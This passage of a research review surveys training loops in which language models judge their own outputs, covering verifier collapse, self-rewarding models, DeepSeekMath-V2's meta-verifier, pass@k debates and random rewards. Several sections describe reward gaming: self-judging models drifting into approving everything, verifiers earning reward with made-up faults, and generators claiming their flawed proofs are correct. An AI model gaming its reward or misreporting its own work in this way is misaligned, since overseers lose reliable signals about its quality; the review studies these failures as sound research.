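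The gains were smaller on a broader set of reasoning problems, some of which had no answer that could be checked automatically. The 4B model improved from 75.8% to 77.4% on MATH500 and from 84.5% to 87.4% on word problems with tables, while its score on school arithmetic hardly changed. Doubling the number of training examples from 20,000 to 40,000 helped little and lowered some scores. Qi and colleagues suspect that the model could not tell sound reasoning from plausible mistakes, but without an answer key they could not rule out other causes.

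The studies disagree about when to use a limited supply of outside help. In Sun and colleagues' equations, the final result depends on how much outside data is used and hardly at all on when. They tested this by adding responses from a stronger model early, evenly or late, and accuracy differed by only 0.5 to 2.2 points. But the outside responses changed average accuracy by only −0.8 to +3.4 points compared with using none, so their timing could not have made much difference.

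The order mattered more in Qi and colleagues' experiments. When the 4B model trained on its own verdicts for easy puzzles and then on an answer key for harder ones, it reached 53.3% accuracy, the same as with an answer key throughout. When the answer key came first and its own verdicts second, it reached at most 48.0%. The answer key may have helped more in the second round partly because those puzzles were harder. But when both rounds used the easy puzzles, training on its own verdicts and then on an answer key still brought the model to 53.2%, compared with 43.3% for two rounds of its own verdicts.

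## Whether the verifier can improve along with the generator

As a generator improves, its remaining mistakes become harder to spot. A fixed verifier will accept more of them, and training will then reinforce them. A training loop meant to run for a long time therefore needs a verifier that improves too.

### Stronger generators make subtler mistakes

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models judge one another's answers to questions in mathematics, general knowledge and logic, without an answer key. On the mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly weak generator, but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. In all three subjects, nearly every verifier rejected a smaller share of wrong answers when the generator was stronger. The comparison used only problems that every generator sometimes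 got wrong, which makes it less likely that the strong generators' errors came from harder problems.

The verifiers' acceptance rate for right answers changed much less. If a verifier accepts 95% of right answers from both generators, its Youden's $J$ falls from 0.63 for the weak generator to 0.12 for the strong one. If each generator is also right 40% of the time, keeping only the accepted answers raises accuracy to about 66% for the weak generator and 43% for the strong one.

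Weak generators often contradict themselves or make obvious mistakes. Strong generators more often make one early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it, so the whole solution reads well. When Zhou and colleagues had another model look for surface-level errors, it found fewer in the solutions of stronger generators.

A somewhat better verifier doesn't solve the problem. With strong generators, GPT-4o was little more useful as a verifier than a model with seven billion parameters, and filtering with either one raised accuracy by at most about 10 percentage points. Models that solve more problems tend to be better verifiers, so checking may improve as a by-product of training. But on hard mathematics problems this relationship mostly disappeared. The average of the rates at which verifiers accepted right answers and rejected wrong ones levelled off at about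 65%, or a $J$ of 0.3.

These results compare different generators, whereas training changes a single generator over time. Gupta and Joshi point out that nobody has directly measured how often a generator in reinforcement learning comes to produce errors that its verifier misses and rewards. They do report that one process reward model lost accuracy as reinforcement learning went on. In another study they describe, judges graded medical answers against lists of criteria. Among the criteria that a weak judge newly credited during training, the share it credited wrongly grew from 39% to 65%. A strong judge showed no such trend, so the decline is not inevitable.

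### One set of weights in both roles

If one model is both generator and verifier, every update changes both, and the verifier might keep up automatically. It might also just become more lenient. Let $\pi_\theta(y)$ be the probability that the model writes response $y$, and $V_\theta(y)$ the score it gives that response. Both depend on the same parameters $\theta$, so the gradient of the average score has two parts:

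$$\nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,V_\theta(y) \;=\; \sum_y V_\theta(y)\,\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y) \;+\; \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,\nabla_\theta V_\theta(y).$$

The first sum makes high-scoring responses more likely, while the second raises the scores of whatever the model already writes. Standard reinforcement learning treats the scores as fixed and uses only the first sum. Each step still changes the verifier, because it shares parameters with the generator, and the reward does not penalize the verifier for becoming more lenient.

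*Soft-SVeRL* calls the result *always-yes collapse*. A second cause, according to the paper, is that the verifier shares the generator's habits and so tends to be most overconfident about the responses the generator most readily produces. The experiments trained Cohere's Command R7B to follow instructions with several requirements. DeepSeek-R1 turned each prompt into a checklist, the model judged its own responses item by item, and the reward was the share of items it judged satisfied. Within 400 updates, the model's score on IFEval, a test of 541 prompts whose requirements a program can check, fell from 73.9% to 55.1%.

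The stabilising method has three parts:

- The model judges each checklist item several times, which reduces random error.
- It also trains as a verifier, both on examples with known labels and on its own recent responses. With eight votes per item, six or more approvals label an item as satisfied and three or fewer label it as failed. Items with four or five approvals are left out.
- A penalty discourages approvals within any response that did not pass its whole checklist.

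The penalty can also apply to correct approvals, because a response that breaks one requirement may meet all the others. This may be why a small penalty worked better than a large one (75.6% versus 74.8%).

| Verifier during training | Updates | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 73.9% |
| The model itself, without safeguards | 400 | 55.1% |
| A frozen copy of the starting model | 200 | 73.8% |
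| The model itself, with labelled examples, three votes and the small penalty | 100 | 75.6% |
| The same, plus its own recent responses | 100 | 76.3% |
| The same, with eight votes | 100 | 77.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 500 | 84.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 500 | 85.0% |
| A program that checks the rules | 500 | 88.9% |

The model did not improve when a frozen copy of its starting version was the verifier, while the version that kept training as a verifier gained about three points. This suggests that improving the verifier helped, although the frozen copy had only one vote per item. The larger outside verifiers helped far more. The stabilised runs lasted only 100 updates, so they don't show that the method would still prevent a collapse at 400.

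Outside information enters through the labelled examples and the checklists, which a stronger model wrote. The model judges its own outputs during training, but people or programs first had to show it what a correct verdict looks like. This is self-improvement only in the loose sense that the model serves as its own judge.

### Self-Rewarding Language Models

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) popularized the idea of a judge that improves with the generator. They fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written examples of following instructions and 1,630 examples of grading a response out of five. The model had written the grading examples itself, and the researchers kept only those whose grades agreed with human rankings.

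The model then wrote four responses to each new prompt and graded each one three times. The responses with the highest and lowest average grades became a training pair for DPO. The resulting model repeated the process, which gave the researchers three versions. The second and third had learned from the model's own grades.

Yuan and colleagues tested the judge by measuring how often it ranked two responses in the same order as people did. Agreement was 65.1% without the grading examples and 78.7% with them. It rose to 80.4% and 81.7% over the two rounds of self-training, although those rounds added no new grading examples. They suggest that grading is a kind of instruction-following, so practice at one helps with the other.

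About four-fifths of the total improvement in judging therefore came from examples filtered by human rankings. The test responses were also human-written and stayed the same throughout. A judge can get better at ranking these while getting worse at finding faults in its own responses as they become more polished. Zhou and colleagues' results point to this problem.

The model's answers seemed to improve. Its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 9.9% to 20.4% between the first and third versions, and a small blind comparison by the researchers themselves also showed improvement. But responses more than doubled in length, and Yuan and colleagues note that longer answers tend to get higher ratings. Gains in mathematics and reasoning were small, and accuracy on school arithmetic fell from 60.3% to 57.7%. The researchers conclude that the method mainly helped the model use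 knowledge it already had, and they expect the improvement to level off.

The two later rounds come close to strict self-improvement, since the model produced every training score. The only outside help came from another model, which wrote the prompts, and Claude 2, which helped choose when to stop training. But the model's judging improved by only three percentage points over those rounds, and nobody ran the loop for longer. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) reports that later researchers had the model also judge its own judgements, but that existing methods of this kind still did poorly in mathematics.

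### DeepSeekMath-V2 and the check on the verifier

Mathematical proofs in ordinary language are a harder test, because a program can't compare them with an answer key. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) started with a model's attempts at 17,503 contest problems. Mathematicians graded a sample of these proofs, giving 1 if a proof was complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it was sound apart from minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it was fatally flawed. A verifier learned to write an analysis of each proof and then give its own grade $s'$. Its reward was $1-|s'-s|$, where $s$ was the mathematicians' grade.

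A verifier can get this reward by giving a flawed proof the right grade, even if the faults it cites don't exist. Shao and colleagues therefore had mathematicians grade the verifier's analyses as well, and trained a *meta-verifier* to predict those grades. The verifier then got full reward only if its grade was right and the meta-verifier accepted its reasons. The average quality score of its analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the grades. But these scores came from the meta-verifier, and the verifier had just been trained to raise them, so over-optimisation may explain some of the rise.

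The generator starts as a copy of the verifier and learns to write a proof followed by an assessment of its own work. Its reward is

$$0.76\,s \;+\; 0.24\,\big(1-|s'-s|\big)\,m,$$

where $s$ is now the verifier's grade for the proof, $s'$ is the generator's own grade, and $m$ is the quality of its self-assessment. With a perfect self-assessment, a proof that the verifier accepts earns 1. A proof that it rejects earns 0.24 if the generator admits the failure and nothing if it claims success. Before this training, the generator tended to declare its proofs correct even when the verifier could easily find the flaws.

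The verifier stays fixed while the generator trains, so the generator can't make it more lenient, as the generator in Soft-SVeRL did. But the generator can still learn to make errors that the verifier misses, so the researchers retrain the verifier between rounds on the generator's latest proofs, much as prover-verifier games train each new verifier on the previous prover's tricks.

At first, mathematicians graded these new proofs with help from the model. In the last two rounds, an automatic procedure replaced them. The verifier analyses each proof many times, and the meta-verifier checks every analysis that reports a fault. If the meta-verifier confirms enough of the analyses that give the lowest grade, the proof gets that grade. If no analysis finds a genuine fault, the proof gets a 1. Unclear cases can be discarded or sent to a mathematician.

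Labels based on repeated analyses are better than any single verdict. If one analysis catches a subtle flaw 10% of the time, at least one of 64 independent analyses will catch it 99.9% of the time. Retraining the verifier on the resulting labels can teach it to catch similar flaws in one attempt, which is a form of sharpening. This method also relies on checking being easier than producing, since confirming a fault already pointed out is easier than finding it.

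The two safeguards don't cover every kind of error. The meta-verifier removes false alarms, and repeating the analysis catches flaws that the verifier notices only some of the time. If a misconception makes the model miss a flaw every time, 64 analyses are no better than one, and the flawed proof enters the next round of training labelled as perfect. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with experts' judgements, but they don't give an agreement rate.

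The final model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90. Mathematicians graded these proofs, so the results don't rely on the model's own grading. The results depended on a long search, in which the model kept 64 candidate proofs per problem, analysed each one 64 times and revised the best for up to 16 rounds. Shao and colleagues didn't compare the system with one trained against a frozen verifier, so it is unclear how much the improving verifier contributed.

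The process started with human grades, both for proofs and for analyses. The last two rounds can more reasonably be called self-improvement, because the model's own verdicts supplied the labels for new proofs. Chen and colleagues distinguish *bounded* self-improvement, which has a fixed evaluator outside the system, from *open-ended* self-improvement, which also changes the evaluator or its criteria. These rounds fall between the two, because the evaluator changed but the human-written grading rules did not.

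### Learning to verify from reference solutions

Human grades are expensive, and an answer key can show that a solution is wrong but not where. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (Wu and Raghunathan, 2026) uses the fact that a model finds mistakes more easily when it can see a correct solution. For example, a model that may overlook a missing case in a proof on its own can notice that the reference solution covers three cases and the attempt only two.

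They use the same model, Qwen3-8B, as both teacher and student. The student reads a problem $x$ and an attempt $y$, then writes a verdict and an explanation. The teacher reads these too, but also sees the reference solution $y^*$. Training reduces

$$D\big(V_{\text{student}}(\cdot \mid x, y)\;\big\|\;V_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid x, y, y^*)\big),$$

where $D$ measures the difference between the probabilities that the two assign to possible feedback. The comparison uses text that the student writes, so the student learns from situations it gets itself into. Fine-tuning on feedback written by the teacher did not help in their experiments. Reinforcement learning also rewards the student for correct verdicts. After training, it works without reference solutions.

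The researchers tested this on two groups of competition problems, those that Qwen3-8B solved in fewer than one in five attempts and those it never solved in 32. The verifier accepted each solution or explained what was wrong, and the generator revised rejected ones for up to 20 rounds. With an untrained verifier, the verifier's scores rose from round to round while accuracy stagnated, because revision made wrong solutions look more plausible without correcting them. The trained verifier raised final accuracy from 20.6% to 27.4% on the first group and to 5.5% on the second. A version of DeepSeek's meta-verifier had little effect, but the researchers had to use GPT-5.2 in place of the original.

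Wu and Raghunathan also tested whether a better generator automatically becomes a better verifier. They trained Qwen3-8B with RLVR until it stopped improving. The trained model solved many more problems than the original but was only slightly better at checking its own solutions. Training it further to verify with reference solutions then substantially improved its verification.

### Training with the verifier in the loop

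Wu and Raghunathan next took the model that RLVR could no longer improve and trained it as the generator within the cycle of feedback and revision. They kept the verifier frozen and scored the final solution against an answer key. The table shows accuracy on both groups of problems combined.

| Further training | First attempt | After 20 rounds of feedback |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.7% | 30.4% |
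| With the model's own feedback | 29.8% | 39.4% |
| With feedback from the trained verifier | 31.2% | 43.3% |

With the trained verifier, first-attempt accuracy rose by about 30% in relative terms, even though the reward depended only on the final solution. Using the same computation for more RLVR brought no gain.

Without special training in verification, the model's own feedback produced 6.1 percentage points of this 7.5-point gain. Wu and Raghunathan conclude that the feedback loop accounts for most of the improvement in first attempts, while the trained verifier matters more when the model revises its work.

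One possible reason is that revision gives reinforcement learning more successes to learn from. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, eight attempts will all fail 92% of the time, and when they do, GRPO gives the model nothing to learn from. If feedback raises the success rate to 10%, all eight fail only 43% of the time. What the model learns from successful revisions may carry over to its first attempts.

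The full method uses two kinds of outside information. Reference solutions train the verifier, and answer keys determine the rewards for both the verifier's verdicts and the generator's final answers. The version that uses the model's own feedback needs no reference solutions, but it still needs the answer keys. The method counts as self-improvement in the sense that no person grades the feedback and no stronger model provides it.

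Chen and colleagues ask whether training a verifier this way escapes the circularity of self-checking or "merely relocates it". For problems with reference solutions, it does escape, because the teacher can compare an attempt with something the model didn't write. The trained verifier also worked on new problems, after the researchers removed any that closely resembled the training set. But they ran only one round, with the verifier fixed while the generator improved. Finding out whether the two can keep improving together would require retraining the verifier on the new generator's mistakes, repeating this for several rounds, and measuring each time how many wrong solutions the verifier still rejects.

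Reference solutions are also unavailable for problems nobody has solved. DeepSeek's method can still be used on these problems, because its automatic labels require only the model's own analyses. But if every analysis misses a flaw, it is least likely to be discovered on these problems.

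## Whether training adds abilities or makes existing ones more reliable

Reinforcement learning can create abilities almost from nothing. AlphaGo Zero started with random moves and became a superhuman Go player. A language model, however, has already learned from a huge amount of text before reinforcement learning begins. When its scores rise, it may have learned something new, or it may only succeed more often at what it could already do occasionally. Researchers have debated this since 2025, mostly in connection with RLVR.

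The dispute is over whether a trained model solves problems that its starting version would not solve in any feasible number of samples. The number has to be feasible because a language model gives almost every response some tiny probability. With unlimited samples, even a program that picked tokens at random would eventually write a correct proof.

### Pass@k as a test of new ability

Researchers usually test this by comparing the pass@k of the starting model and the trained model. At $k=1$, pass@k measures average accuracy, which should rise in either case. At $k=256$, it roughly measures how many problems a model can solve at all. As $k$ grows, the trained model should stay ahead if training adds abilities, but the starting model should catch up if training only makes existing abilities more reliable.

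Suppose a model is tested on 100 problems. It solves each of 80 problems in 5% of its attempts and never solves the other 20. Its pass@1 is 4%, and its pass@256 is 80%, because 256 attempts are almost certain to include a success on each of the 80. After training, it solves 60 of those 80 in half of its attempts and the other 20 of those 80 less than once in 100,000 attempts. Pass@1 has risen to 30%, but pass@256 has fallen to 60%.

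### Starting models ahead at large k

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models led at $k=1$, but their starting versions overtook them once $k$ reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, a starting model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 percentage points ahead of its trained version at $k=128$.

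The table shows one of their own training runs. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others.

| Updates | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the gain in accuracy came in the first 150 updates, which reduced pass@256 by almost nothing. Later updates improved accuracy only a little and reduced pass@256 more. Across six training algorithms, pass@256 ranged from 67.0% to 69.7%, so some of the algorithms roughly preserved what the starting model could solve.

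The results for individual problems also support the sceptics. Of the 30 problems in the AIME 2024 competition, the starting model solved 23 with repeated sampling and the trained model solved 19, all of which the starting model had also solved. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and its starting version had solved 19 of those.

By contrast, a model fine-tuned on a stronger model's solutions stayed ahead of its starting version at every $k$, which shows that the test can detect a wider range of abilities. Yue and colleagues suggest that RLVR cannot do the same because the starting model's tendencies determine which responses it generates during training. Responses that depart from those tendencies are mostly nonsense and earn no reward, so training reinforces approaches the model already uses.

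### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A model can also reach a right answer by luck, which is more likely when $k$ is large. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 23% chance of finding the right one in 256 attempts and a 64% chance in 1,024. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore counted an attempt as a success only if the answer was right and another language model judged the reasoning correct. On this measure, a trained model with 32 billion parameters beat its starting version at every $k$ up to 1,024.

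They also prove that GRPO favours correct reasoning even though it checks only the final answer, as long as correct reasoning leads to right answers more often than faulty reasoning does. Suppose 30% of a model's attempts reason correctly, and these reach the right answer 90% of the time, compared with 20% for the rest. After GRPO's normalisation, correct reasoning gets an average value of about +1.0 and faulty reasoning about −0.4. But the theorem describes how correct reasoning becomes more common once a model already produces some, which is compatible with the sceptics' view.

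Lucky guesses can't fully explain these results. Yue and colleagues read the starting model's successful solutions to the hardest school arithmetic problems it had solved, and found valid reasoning for 24 of the 25 problems. They saw the same pattern in programming, where a model is very unlikely to pass a full set of unit tests by luck. But the evidence on programming is mixed. Wen and colleagues cite another team whose trained model kept its lead over the starting model on a newer set of programming problems. That team concluded that the starting model had been guessing.

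### Longer training and hidden gains

Another objection is that the earlier experiments were too short and too narrow. ProRL, a project on prolonged reinforcement learning, suggested that most of them covered a single subject and stopped before the model had explored much. According to Wen and colleagues, ProRL reported new patterns of reasoning but also acknowledged a loss at large $k$. Longer training alone does not seem to be enough, since more updates on the same problems lowered pass@256 in Yue and colleagues' run.

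Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that a falling average can hide new abilities. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k, \qquad \frac{d\,\text{pass@}k}{dp} = k\,(1-p)^{k-1}.$$

If the chance $p$ that a single attempt succeeds is 1/8, pass@256 is already almost exactly 1 and raising $p$ adds nothing, but if $p$ is 0.001, pass@256 is 23% and each small increase helps a lot. RLVR typically samples eight answers per problem, so a problem with even one success is probably already solvable in 256 attempts. Further training on that problem can't raise its pass@256, but it can make the model's answers less varied and stop it from solving other problems.

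In one experiment, Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on about 7,500 problems for 20 passes. Between the fifth pass and the last, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Some problems that the starting model had failed 256 times became solvable early in training, but a larger number became unsolvable as training went on.

Some of the apparent gains could be luck. A model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average has a 60% chance of failing 256 times in a row and, even without training, a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 256. Chen, Zheng and colleagues analysed this noise and also tried training only on problems with no success in eight samples. Pass@256 then rose above the starting model's on difficult benchmarks. Since every sample had failed, training could only make those failed answers less likely,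 which left more probability for other attempts.

Their final method gives most weight to such problems. It raised pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 53.3% to 63.3%, while GRPO lowered it to 46.7%. But AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the gain is just three. On three larger benchmarks, the method's scores stayed within half a point of the starting model's. These results are stronger evidence that training can preserve abilities than that it can add them.

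Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, report a larger effect across five models from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families. Ordinary RLVR lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 percentage points, while their method raised it by 9.8. In each of three rounds, they found the problems at the edge of what the model could solve in 256 attempts. A teacher model wrote solutions to 20 of them, and the model trained on those solutions before reinforcement learning continued. The gain therefore depended on outside information, as in Yue and colleagues' experiment with a stronger model's solutions. About 60 worked solutions were enough to produce it.

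### Combining known skills

It is hard to know what a model could already do when its training data included much of the internet. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, avoided this problem by inventing 25 operations on strings of text, such as reordering or removing characters, and giving them meaningless names like "func_16". They first taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct each operation separately, then hid the definitions and trained it to predict the result of applying one operation after another. They tested the model on operations that had not appeared in this second stage.

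| Second stage of training | Two operations | Three operations |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single operations | under 25% | near 0% |
| Fine-tuning on correct solutions with two operations | 15% | at most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on two operations | 64% | 27% |

After reinforcement learning on problems with two operations, the model solved about 15% of problems with four operations, up from 1%. On the hardest problems, the starting model's pass@k was near zero, and training raised it substantially. On problems the starting model already solved well, training mostly made it more reliable. A benchmark that mixes these two kinds of problems can therefore hide the new ability, an effect Yuan, Chen and colleagues call the "reranking illusion".

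The skill of combining operations also carried over to a different task. The model had learned the basic steps of Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target, but had never practised combining those steps. After training on strings, it solved 35% of three-step Countdown problems.

Other experiments suggest that this works only under certain conditions. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on pairs of separate mathematical skills and found limited improvement on problems that needed both, which agrees with the poor results above for training on single operations. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (Cheng, Yin and colleagues, 2025) found that reinforcement learning produced new combined strategies only if the model had first mastered each skill.

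*Select and Improve* (2026) reports a stricter condition. Reinforcement learning extended the model's ability from two-part problems to problems with three to five parts, but only if earlier fine-tuning had included some two-part examples. Without them, the model did not improve, even though it had the separate skills. The results may differ because Yuan, Chen and colleagues began reinforcement learning with two-part problems, which their model could sometimes solve. In *Select and Improve*, this training began with three-part problems, where successes may have been too rare to learn from.

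Combining problems also helps with ordinary mathematics. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of existing problems so that the answer to one became an input to the other. On new three-part problems, a model with 4 billion parameters scored 69.4% after this training and 40.3% after training on the original problems. For a model with 30 billion parameters, the scores were 78.4% and 58.5%. These figures are average accuracy, so they don't show whether the starting models could have solved the same problems with more attempts.

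*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) studies the structure of solutions to Countdown. After training, models solved problems with more numbers than they had practised on and used arrangements of steps not seen in training. They learned arrangements that split the work evenly earlier than those that formed one long chain, and some long chains remained difficult.

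Researchers have also looked for new abilities inside the network. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found 13 internal features whose link to reasoning was undetectable early in training but clear by the end. This suggests training changed how the model reasons, but not that the starting model would have failed on the same problems.

### How solved problems make harder ones reachable

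Both sides may be describing the same process at different scales. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the chance of completing a chain of steps falls exponentially with the chain's length. Suppose a model gets each step right 30% of the time. It solves a ten-step problem about once in 170,000 attempts, so 256 samples would almost certainly all fail. But it solves a two-step problem 9% of the time, which gives training correct solutions to reinforce. If practice on two-step problems raises its accuracy to 80% per step, it will solve the ten-step problem 11% of the time.

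Training has only made each step more reliable, yet the model can now solve a problem it could not before. Repeating this with gradually harder problems can lead a model to solutions far beyond those its starting version could find by sampling. This is why training loops in which a model sets its own problems try to match the difficulty to the model's skill.

This is consistent with the data-processing inequality, because a model can get better at using the information it already has without receiving any more. In the string experiment, the model had learned every operation before it learned to combine them, so what it had learned was enough to determine the answers.

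An external check also adds information, and easy problems let it add more. The average information in a right-or-wrong verdict is

$$-p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. In the example, a verdict on a two-step attempt carries about 0.44 bits, while a verdict on a ten-step attempt carries about 0.0001, because it is almost certain to be "wrong". Starting with the easier problems makes each check nearly 4,000 times more informative. A closed loop gets no such information, but it can still make harder problems reachable if its own verdicts are mostly right.

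### Random and wrong rewards

The most striking evidence that training can bring out existing abilities is that random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested random rewards and four others on this model. It scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before the training.

| What earned the reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
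| The starting model's majority answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box, right or wrong | 13.8 |

Before training, the model wrote Python code as part of its reasoning in 65% of answers, although it could not run the code. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Under the uninformative rewards, the share of answers with code rose to 90% or more. Shao, Li and colleagues then skipped training and made the model begin its answers with "Let's solve this using Python". Accuracy rose by 15 points, or 70% of the gain from random rewards. The same sentence lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy from 36.8% to 15.2%, since that model had no useful habit of writing code.

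Random rewards should cancel out on average. In a 2026 revision of the paper, Shao, Li and colleagues attribute the rise in accuracy mainly to *clipping*, a rule in GRPO that cuts off an update once a token's probability has changed by more than a set proportion. With a limit of 20%, a token with probability 0.9 can't rise enough to reach the limit, so clipping restricts only its falls, while a token with probability 0.01 can reach the limit in both directions. On balance, this makes the model's usual choices more likely. When the researchers turned clipping off, accuracy no longer rose consistently and varied by chance from run to run.

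The gains may also reflect a misleadingly low starting score or memorised test problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that this model performs much worse with the official chat format, so much of the apparent gain only restored the accuracy it already had without that format. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that such training makes a model retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning. Consistent with this, Gupta and Joshi report that the gains from random rewards mostly disappeared on AIME 2025, a competition newer than the model.

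Memorisation may not be the whole explanation either. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2026) reports that uninformative rewards can help even when the test problems are not contaminated. It also finds that clipping makes outputs less random, but that this alone is not enough to improve accuracy. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) gave random rewards to an early version of OLMo-2, an open model outside the Qwen family, using random tokens in place of questions. The outcome depended strongly on whether the prompt also contained an instruction to solve a maths problem. The paper concludes that random updates can strengthen useful behaviour if the prompt already brings it out.

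These results weaken the evidence from any study that tests a new reward only on Qwen models. Shao, Li and colleagues found that TTRL worked consistently on Qwen models but often failed on others. Several of the best-known results on self-training, including Shafayat and colleagues' results with majority votes, come from the same model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. A useful control is to train the same model with random rewards and count only the gain beyond what those rewards produce. A study should also include other model families and problems newer than the models.

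Contamination affects the dispute over new abilities too. If a model has memorised an answer but rarely produces it, the problem counts as one it could already solve, which inflates its pass@256. This favours the sceptics on old benchmarks. But Yue and colleagues found the same pattern with Llama, so contamination is unlikely to explain all their results.

### What would settle the dispute

A decisive test would need many more samples. If a model fails all 256 attempts at a problem, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that its success rate is below about 1.2%. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 attempts, all of them failures. If the starting model fails that many times and the trained model succeeds within a few attempts, training has added an ability in the sense that matters here. Training has only made existing abilities more reliable if the starting model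 eventually solves nearly all the problems that seemed newly solvable after training.

A test of whether training adds abilities should use problems that neither the starting model nor the trained model could have memorised, and it should check the reasoning as well as the answer. Training should not include a stronger model's solutions, because any new ability could then come from that model. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) also recommends counting the problems that the trained model can't solve but the starting model could, since an average score combines gains and losses.

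*RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* comes close to this design. It trained a model from scratch on chains of simple rules for rewriting symbols, so everything the model had seen was known and every step could be checked. Reinforcement learning rewarded only the final answer. The resulting model solved new problems that its starting version rarely solved even with far more samples. Fine-tuning on correct solutions helped at first but levelled off. This is good evidence that RLVR can add abilities, but in a small artificial setting. Wen and colleagues note that most RLVR studies use models with at most 32 billion parameters because of the cost, so the balance between new abilities and greater reliability could differ in the largest models.
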